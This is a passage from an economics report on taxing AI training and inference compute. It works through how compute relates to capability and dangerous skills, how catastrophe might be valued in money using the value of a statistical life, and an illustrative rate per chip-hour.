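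Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so N × B is nearly proportional to training compute. Apart from its cap, the data tax therefore works much like a flat tax per FLOP of training, and it implicitly assumes the proportional curve. Lester objected that once GPT-5 exists, charging a billion dollars to train something like the original ChatGPT does nothing to reduce existential risk. Lester suggested taxing only models with, for example, at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leading one, with the tax rising the further a model is above that threshold.

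The proposal considered steeper formulas but kept a linear one because a steeper fee could fall too far if models became more efficient. Suppose the fee is $1 trillion for a model of the size people think is dangerous, and someone then achieves the same ability with half the parameters. Under the linear formula, the fee falls to $500 billion, which would still deter almost anyone. Under an exponential formula, it could fall by a factor of a million. A tax that closely follows an S-shaped curve has the same weakness, because it depends on an accurate estimate of where the threshold lies.

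Lester admitted that the objection rests on the intuition that a model's danger depends on its size relative to the best model, at least until AI reaches human level. The intuition seems sound for loss of control, where the worry is that a new system will behave in ways nobody has seen before. It is weaker for misuse, because a second-best model can still help people build weapons.

### A catastrophe brought forward

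A company whose training run sets a new record may be only three months ahead of a rival who would have done the same. In that case, the run brings the danger forward by three months rather than creating a new one. More compute in general could likewise change the date of a catastrophe without changing its eventual probability.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan divides the danger into state hazard, which grows with each month that people use a model of a given capability, and step hazard, which grows with each gain in capability because stronger models have properties that nobody yet knows. If all the danger were step hazard, and nobody learned anything about safety along the way, the total danger would be the same at any speed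 of progress, and compute would affect only how soon the danger arrived.

The harm from one unit of compute would then be the value of the time it takes away. Write y for the value of one more year without the catastrophe and T for its date:

**rate = P × y × (−dT/dC)**

The last factor is how far one more unit brings the date forward. If the $100 trillion stands for an endless series of equal yearly losses, discounted at 2 percent a year, then y is $2 trillion. If P is 1 percent and an extra billion chip-hours brings the date forward by a day, the expected harm is about $55 million, or five and a half cents per chip-hour, compared with $10 under the proportional curve. If the catastrophe is decades away, discounting makes the figure smaller still. The harm per chip-hour is proportional to P, so the surveys of total risk would be directly useful if someone could also estimate the change in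 the date.

Forecasts with a fixed end date may not show whether extra compute makes a catastrophe more likely or only makes it happen sooner. If extra compute moves a certain catastrophe from 2101 to 2099, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 rises from zero to 100 percent, although people lose only two years. A government that multiplied this increase by V would charge the full V instead of the value of those two years.

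Losing time does more damage if people would have used it to prepare. In Gan's model, safety researchers add to a stock of knowledge every month, and that knowledge reduces all later hazard. In the main scenario, the period lasts 18 months, half of all compute goes to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. One more month would lower that chance by about two percentage points. Raising capability research from 50 to 51 percent of all compute, a 2 percent increase in its compute, shortens the period by 0.11 months, which by the same arithmetic raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.23 percentage points. The implied risk elasticity is roughly 0.15, so the marginal damage would be about 15 percent of the average.

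This gives a slope, which the surveys can't provide, but it depends on assumptions. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of safety learning to fit another number in the same example. Gan also assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace to 71 percent of what it was. Under some other settings, slowing down increases the risk because the extra months of state hazard outweigh the extra learning.

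### From compute to general capability

Choosing among these curves based on evidence would require tracing how compute affects a model's general capability, how that capability affects dangerous skills, and how those skills lead to actual harm. The evidence is best for the first step.

Compute has its most regular effect on a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of the use of compute to judge weapons risk, recounts the history. Researchers at OpenAI found steady relationships between loss and a model's size, data and training compute. Work on a family of models called Chinchilla then showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. These relationships are known as scaling laws, and for compute they have the form:

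**loss = E + q/C^α**

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and q and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part by 11 percent. But researchers can't tell from a small, predictable fall in loss what new abilities the model will have, and any danger would come from those abilities.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured capability more directly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place all the models and benchmarks on a single scale. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes trained by the same recipe. Capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute, by an average of 0.39 units for every tenfold increase. GPT-4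 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, so at that rate a developer who increased only compute would need about 500 times as much to get from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's. Because the rate differs among the three families, the multiple could be anywhere from 190 to 6,300.

On a single test, the relationship between compute and score is more like an S-curve. Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. They must flatten as they approach 100 percent. If a dangerous skill works like one of these tests, it will stay low until compute passes a threshold, even if general capability rises smoothly.

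Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found a power law instead. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. Across the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon rose with training compute to the power of about 0.45, so doubling the compute made it about 37 percent longer. A single exponent fitted both families well over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but the curve bent downwards somewhat at the top of that range. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they don't regard results from two families as decisive.

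A logarithmic curve on a capability scale and a power law in time horizon can describe much the same behaviour, even though the two curves would imply different taxes. Ho and colleagues found that each additional unit on their capability scale multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Combined with their slope for compute, this means the horizon rises with compute to the power of 0.62, which is fairly close to Whitfill's estimate. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no scale of this kind has natural units, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The shape of a capability curve therefore can't settle the shape of the risk curve unless we also know how much danger each step on the scale adds.

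The exponent of 0.45 applies to a developer who puts more compute into an unchanged recipe. Researchers also use compute to run experiments that lead to better recipes, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that all improvements to the recipe depend on this experimental compute. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so on that assumption the exponent for total research compute is close to 1, about twice 0.45. They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The model then projects that AI able to do a month-long task with a 50% success rate will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, which supports the view that compute affects timing.

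Data from before 2026 may be a poor guide to how much compute contributes now. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Much of that gain came from better methods and more inference compute, which a count of training FLOP would miss. In a study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research. That research also uses compute, so an hour of inference inside a laboratory may now add to the capability of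 the next model.

### From general capability to dangerous skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for skills that could help an attacker. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, each task asks a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the time for the rest. It used these times to calculate the length of task that each model could complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or increased nearly sixfold each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

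AISI also runs longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated company network, starting from inside it. Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second exercise, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. Models got further when AISI let them generate more text, up to 100 million tokens, and would probably have improved with a higher limit. At least for hacking, then, the compute an attacker uses to run a model adds to the danger, as does the compute a company used to train it.

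The results in biology are less precise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. AI systems are also helping non-experts succeed at lab work they could not have done before, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This lab success is more relevant to the risk of an engineered pandemic than exam scores are, but an attacker would still have to get the materials, avoid detection and carry out every step of the work.

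These trends show dangerous skills rising with general capability, but AISI plots them against time, not compute. Newer models have had more training compute, but also better methods, better data and more inference compute, so crediting the whole rise to training compute would make the estimated slope too steep, probably by a large factor. A better experiment would give AISI's hacking tasks to large and small models trained by the same recipe, as Whitfill and colleagues did with general software tasks.

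The tests are also becoming too easy. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. AISI had to limit each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to get a measurable result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 software tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

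Two outside checks suggest that the growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant exponent between compute and task length may therefore depend partly on which tasks were in the test.

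Some of the best evidence is secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access and then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A tax office might be able to demand such data, but outside economists checking its tax rate could not.

### From dangerous skills to harm

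The steps so far rest on tests with known designs, but the last step, from what a model can do to what happens in the world, depends mostly on judgement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the risks with growing but partial evidence. It notes that experts often disagree about these risks because they differ on how to interpret models' abilities and on how those abilities turn into risk. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI cautions that its results don't show how models would do against real, defended systems. The same hacking skills help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

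Murray and colleagues' model bridges this gap for cybercrime, though its estimates vary widely. Nobody has comparable records for estimating the risk from engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape control.

A little algebra shows how much depends on this gap. If compute affects risk through the length of task that AI can do, the risk elasticity is the product of two others:

**risk elasticity = (% change in task length per 1% more compute) × (% change in risk per 1% longer tasks)**

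Whitfill estimates the first factor at about 0.45. Nobody has measured the second. If it is 1, the risk elasticity is 0.45 and the tax in the invented world is $4.50 per chip-hour. If it is 0.1, the tax is 45 cents. If longer tasks help defenders more than attackers, the second factor and the tax are both negative.

The second factor may not be constant either, and the right curve depends on how it behaves. If risk is proportional to task length, P follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.45. If each doubling of task length adds the same number of percentage points, P is logarithmic in compute. If catastrophe requires AI that can work alone for a month, P is S-shaped. All three curves fit the measured link between compute and task length equally well.

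In the S-shaped case, the government would also need to know how far away the threshold is. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, could do 12-hour software tasks half the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length grows as training compute to the power 0.45 and methods don't improve, a developer starting from 12 hours would need about 350 times as much training compute to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. The developer would need about 8 times as much starting from 66 hours, and about 2,100 times as much starting from 5.3 hours. A government relying on that measurement could not have known whether the steep part of the curve was one generation of models away or several, and so whether the right tax was close to zero or close to its peak.

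## Putting a money value on catastrophe

The tax also depends on V, the money value of the catastrophe. The examples so far used an invented V of $100 trillion. To estimate V, economists usually start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Multiplying the VSL by the number of people alive gives a V for human extinction of about 50 to 1,100 times the invented figure, depending on whose deaths count and at what value. Counting people who haven't been born yet can multiply V by thousands more.

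### The value of a statistical life

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses an example to show how the value of a statistical life (VSL) is calculated. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. The cut would save one life on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it, so the VSL is $10 million. EPA stresses that this isn't what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

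Researchers estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices. If two jobs differ only in that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more, the workers who take it accept $10 million per expected death. Estimates vary with the group studied. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites one of $9 million to $13 million from the job choices of married couples and another of $3 million to $4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist.

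US agencies now value a statistical life at about $14 million, partly because they raise the figure each year with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, values updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust to the year they are studying. According to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, since 1997 EPA has not revised that default to reflect new research.

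The official values have changed less in the past year than the government's willingness to use them. WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reports that EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considers the estimates too uncertain. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL in February and returned to its earlier method, partly because the guidance seemed to inflate the benefits of regulation. If the harm from fine particles is too uncertain to price after decades of research, the same agencies would struggle to defend a price for an AI catastrophe.

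### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones uses the VSL to work out how much society should spend on making AI safer. In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), and otherwise life goes on. The person chooses x to maximise:

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βW, where c = y − x**

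Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consuming c. W is the utility of the rest of the person's life after the period, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

**u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βW**

The left side is the utility the person gives up by spending one more dollar on safety. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. If the right side were larger, it would be worth spending more. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a more convenient form:

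**s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × L**

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and ε is the percentage fall in risk from one percent more safety spending. L is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year, so L is 180. With a risk of 1 percent and an ε of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk.

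Jones regards that as a lower bound and goes on to specify how the risk responds to spending:

**δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−kx))**

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and k determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is one half, and k is set so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

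The baseline answer is almost nine times the rough one, mainly because the baseline calculation assumes that safety spending works much better. At the baseline's best level of spending, ε is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 in the rough calculation, while the other two factors are smaller. Nobody has measured ε, so the baseline answer depends heavily on a guess.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
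|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen settings. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the VSL ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs where the best level was zero fell to 13 percent.

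There is a simple approximate test for when to spend nothing:

**share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes × years × willingness to pay < 1**

Willingness to pay here is the value, in years of GDP per person, of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk. Its baseline value is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and spending is well worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The forecasting tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, which is about 0.05 percent a decade if spread evenly. A government that believed them and accepted Jones's other baseline settings would spend nothing on safety.

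### What carries over to a tax

None of these percentages is a tax rate, because they depend on how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes, while a tax should depend on how much risk a chip-hour adds. If safety research were useless, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, but an extra chip-hour would still add the same risk and should still be taxed.

The willingness to pay for survival carries over to a tax calculation. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For a tax, V is the VSL times the number of people at risk. It should not include Jones's φ, which describes what safety spending can fix. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research, but doesn't try to answer.

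Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness as its discussant but questioned most of its parts. Jones motivates the model with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari points out that Covid clearly killed individuals and that the cost of fighting it was well defined, whereas the AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. That is far below 15.8 percent, but the country may not be spending as much on climate change as it should.

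Lashkari also doubts that one can separate safety spending from AI development, since most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how companies develop it. This is less of a problem for a tax, which acts on development directly. For both safety spending and a tax, however, a VSL leaves out the harm from catastrophes that kill nobody, for instance if AI put most people out of work or gave a few people control of the economy and the state. The probabilities from the survey of AI researchers described earlier cover extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so multiplying them by a V based on deaths would value disempowerment as if everyone had died.

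Finally, Lashkari asks whether people should maximise expected utility when they don't know the probabilities. Some people are averse to ambiguity, meaning they dislike unknown odds more than known ones. One way to model this is to assume they choose the action that does best under the least favourable probability in some plausible set. A government that set its tax this way would use the highest plausible dP/dC instead of an average, so the rate would depend on which values it counted as plausible.

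### From small risks to everyone's death

The VSL comes from people's choices about risks of perhaps one in ten thousand, and it may not hold for larger ones. Martin and Pindyck write it as:

**VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) / ((1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w))**

Here w is a person's wealth and p is the probability of death. The utility of that wealth is u(w) if the person lives and v(w) if the person dies and it goes to heirs. The numerator is the utility the person loses by dying. The denominator is the value of an extra dollar, averaged over living and dying. If an extra dollar is worth less when the person dies than when they live, a higher p shrinks the denominator and raises the VSL. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect, because people who expect to die have less reason to save their money. In an extinction there are no heirs, so v′(w) is zero, and a 10 percent background risk of extinction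 would raise the VSL by about 11 percent (1/0.9), a small correction by the standards of this subject.

Martin and Pindyck say that people might pay much more than the value of a statistical life (VSL) to avoid certain death. But they also cite a 2018 study that estimated a VSL of $8.4 million and a "gunpoint" value, the most a person would pay to escape certain death, of $447,000. One reason for the gap is that people can't pay more than they have. A person with $447,000 can pay $84 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $8.4 million, but can't pay $8.4 million to avoid certain death.

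The same limit applies to whole countries. Martin and Pindyck note that applying a VSL to everyone in a country can easily give a total larger than the country's output over the next 40 years. At $14.1 million each, 340 million Americans come to about $4,800 trillion, which is more than 160 years of US GDP and more than the country could pay.

The VSL is the right measure for tiny changes in probability, which are what a compute tax is based on. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that a million extra chip-hours raise the probability of extinction by one in a billion. At a VSL of $14.1 million, each American would pay 1.4 cents to avoid that increase, which everyone can afford. V only converts such changes into dollars, and the tax doesn't require anyone to pay V itself.

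It becomes misleading when the change in risk is large. Martin and Pindyck calculate what drop in everyone's consumption would be as bad as an event that kills a fraction f of the population. With a VSL equal to seven times lifetime consumption and a common assumption about aversion to risk, their formula reduces to:

**equivalent drop in consumption = 1 − 1/(1 + 7f)**

Simple multiplication would give 7f.

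| Share of people who die | Simple multiplication | Martin and Pindyck's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 87.5% |

The last row applies the formula well beyond its intended use, since Martin and Pindyck justify using the VSL because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. Still, it shows why the two methods disagree. Each dollar is harder to give up than the one before, so people would give up less to remove a large risk than their choices about small risks suggest. Under the same formula, removing a 10 percent risk of extinction would be worth 41 percent of consumption, compared with 70 percent under simple multiplication. A government can therefore use simple multiplication to tax a single chip-hour, but should not use it to decide whether to ban advanced AI altogether.

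V also depends on what else might go wrong. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would permanently give up about 10 percent of their consumption to remove a 2 percent annual chance of a pandemic like the 1918 flu. About 40 percent of that value comes from the threat of economic collapses, because losses hurt more in a future that may be poor. The values of averting different catastrophes also don't simply add up. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) gives an example of five catastrophes that are each worth averting on their own, though the best policy may be to avert only three. Paying to avert the first few leaves people poorer, so they value their remaining money more.

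Even where the VSL works well for each individual, it may understate the harm of human extinction. It gives about the same value to a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people as to the certain death of eight strangers, because both involve eight expected deaths. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of every individual. Many people would say it's worse, because it also ends families and languages and prevents everything that later generations might have done.

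### Whose deaths count, and at what value

A national regulator might count only deaths at home, but an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, provide figures for the rest of the world. They took a US value of $13.4 million and adjusted it for 182 countries by income:

**VSL in a country = US VSL × (its income per person / US income per person)^E**

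E is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL), the percentage change in the VSL for a one percent change in income. In the main estimates E is 1, so a country with a tenth of US income has a tenth of the US VSL. The world average VSL is $3.76 million in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The average is $10.29 million in high-income countries and $360,000 in low-income ones. If E were 1.5 in the poorest countries, as a few studies suggest, their average would fall to $60,000.

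| Deaths counted if everyone dies | Value per life | V |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $14.1 million | $4.8 quadrillion |
| 8.1 billion people, adjusted for income | $3.76 million on average | $30 quadrillion |
| 8.1 billion people, all at the US value | $14.1 million | $114 quadrillion |

Using the last row instead of the first would make the tax 24 times as high. If every country counted only its own deaths, each would set a tax far below the worldwide harm. The US rate would cover about 16 percent of that harm, even with the value of foreign lives adjusted for income. The Pigouvian rule supports counting deaths worldwide when a danger crosses borders, because foreigners are also outside the transaction.

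Adjusting for income is harder to defend. It follows from measuring harm by what people would pay to avoid it, since poor people have less to spend on safety. But it makes one death in a high-income country count as much as about 29 in low-income countries. Pega and colleagues advise analysts to show separately how benefits and costs fall on rich and poor. Another remedy is to give a poor person's dollar more weight. If that weight is inversely proportional to income and E is 1, the two adjustments cancel and every life gets the same value.

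The US government briefly moved in this direction with the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. That edition recommended distributional weights, a global point of view and a 2 percent discount rate, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, objected to the weights and argued that agencies should report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones. President Trump has since revoked the 2023 edition by executive order and reinstated the 2003 edition, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A tax that counted every life in the world equally would now conflict with official US practice.

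### People not yet born

All of these totals leave out future generations. Jones's main results count only people alive today, but a variation adds one future generation as large as the present population. It values each life in that generation at twice that of a 40-year-old American, because a 40-year-old has already lived about half their life. This triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. Jones notes that the judge Richard Posner, in a 2004 book, and Jason Matheny, in a 2007 article, had earlier used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction.

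How much later generations add to the total depends mostly on the discount rate. Kearsley gives 3 and 7 percent as the department's rates. At 3 percent, a death 200 years from now, valued at today's $14.1 million, counts for about $38,000. At 7 percent, it counts for $19. The department also assumes that the VSL grows with incomes, by about 1.1 percent a year. If that continued for 200 years, the $38,000 would become about $352,000.

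One can use the same arithmetic to compare the discounted years of life that people alive today would lose in an extinction with all the years that humanity would lose, including those of future generations. The comparison assumes that the population stays at its present size, that everyone alive has about 41 years left, as a 40-year-old American does, and that each year of life has the same value before discounting.

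| Discount rate | Discounted years lost per living person | Discounted years lost if humanity would otherwise last forever | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13.7 | 14.3 | 1.04 |
| 3% | 23.1 | 33.3 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 28 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |

Counting all future generations adds only 4 percent to V at a discount rate of 7 percent, but triples it at 1 percent, as in Jones's variation. With no discounting and a future of a million years, it multiplies V by about 25,000, and the $30 quadrillion in the earlier table becomes roughly $750 quintillion (a quintillion is a million trillion).

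Economists discount future money because a dollar invested today will grow and people in the future will probably be richer. Neither reason shows that a death in 2226 matters less than one today. Discounting slightly for the chance that something else ends humanity first is easier to justify, but it would support a discount rate nearer 0.1 percent than 3 percent.

A low rate creates a different problem by putting enormous values on small reductions in risk. If V is $750 quintillion, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $750 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call this kind of result an overshoot. They are discussing a prominent argument for longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The argument implies that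 people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for small cuts in existential risk, and Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on that. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now, even if it ignores future generations.

That is a good reason to start by counting only living people when calculating a compute tax. But the case for counting only them is as much political as moral, and it leaves out many voters' concern for their descendants. A government could add the amount that people alive today would pay to protect them. That amount is finite and surveys could estimate it, though people may not give reliable answers to questions about the end of humanity.

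### The dismal theorem

So far V has been finite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite. This result, known as the dismal theorem, requires that utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes shrink too slowly to make up for it. A distribution whose extreme outcomes become rare only slowly has a "fat tail".

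For example, suppose the utility of consuming c is −1/c and normal consumption is 1, which gives a utility of −1. A disaster that cuts consumption to a half lowers utility by 1, to a quarter by 3, to an eighth by 7, and so on. Suppose also that the probabilities of these disasters are 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent, and so on, halving each time. Their expected losses are then 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175, and so on, approaching 0.02. Added over infinitely many possible disasters, the total expected loss is infinite, although the chance of any disaster at all is only 2 percent. If the probabilities fell by three quarters each time instead of by half, the total expected loss would be about 0.027.

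Data cannot easily settle whether the distribution of outcomes has a thin or a fat tail, because the difference lies in events too rare for anyone to have observed. Weitzman argued that this ignorance itself makes the tail fat, because anyone estimating the spread of possible outcomes from a limited record should allow for the chance that the true spread is much wider. The argument is stronger for AI, which has no such record.

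William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a fat tail, it needs people to be so averse to very low consumption that they would give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of it. Nobody behaves that way towards other remote dangers, such as asteroid strikes. Robert Pindyck, Martin's co-author, argued that there must be some limit to how bad an outcome can be. The expected loss is then finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify spending as much as a fat-tailed one, or more. A strong policy may still be right, but the case for it depends on how likely and how severe the bad outcomes are, not only on the shape of the tail.

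In Martin and Pindyck's model, catastrophes can be so frequent and severe that the loss of welfare has no bound, but people's willingness to pay to avoid them can't exceed 100 percent of their consumption. Weitzman also accepted that a calculation needs a limit, and tied it to something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole. But he thought that the answer depends heavily on that value and that nobody knows what it is.

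For AI, counting only living people limits V. At most 8.1 billion people can die, and the VSL gives each death a finite value, so V can't exceed $114 quadrillion at the US value, however fat the tail is. Including fates worse than death or future generations would push V above that limit. Future generations, discounted at 3 percent, raise the limit to about $165 quadrillion. With no discounting and no end to humanity's future, V is infinite, and so is the correct tax on any chip-hour that adds to the risk.

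## A worked rate per chip-hour and per training run

With one set of plausible inputs, the Pigouvian rate is about $2.80 per chip-hour, which is more than it costs to rent an H100 on a one-year contract. At that rate, the charge for a training run of 10^27 FLOP would be about $2 billion. These figures illustrate the method. No government should copy them into law, because changing a single input can move the rate to 13 cents or $94 per chip-hour.

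### The average damage per chip-hour

The calculation starts from the benchmark that Jones uses, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and from the same $10 million per life. Counting only the 340 million people in the United States, the expected harm is

**1% × $10 million × 340 million = $34 trillion**

If the risk is the same every year, that is $3.4 trillion a year, or more than a tenth of US GDP.

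To convert this to an amount per chip-hour, we need the number of AI chips in the world. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide.

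The total has grown a lot since then. The largest makers shipped the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend held, makers added about 33 million during 2026. The total would then have averaged about 34 million over the year and reached about 53 million by the end.

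The illustration assumes that 30 million H100-equivalents run all year. That is a little below the 34 million because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the data count chips that makers have delivered, and some of those are still waiting for a data centre. Thirty million chips running for 8,760 hours make 263 billion chip-hours, so the average damage is

**$3.4 trillion / 263 billion = about $13 per chip-hour**

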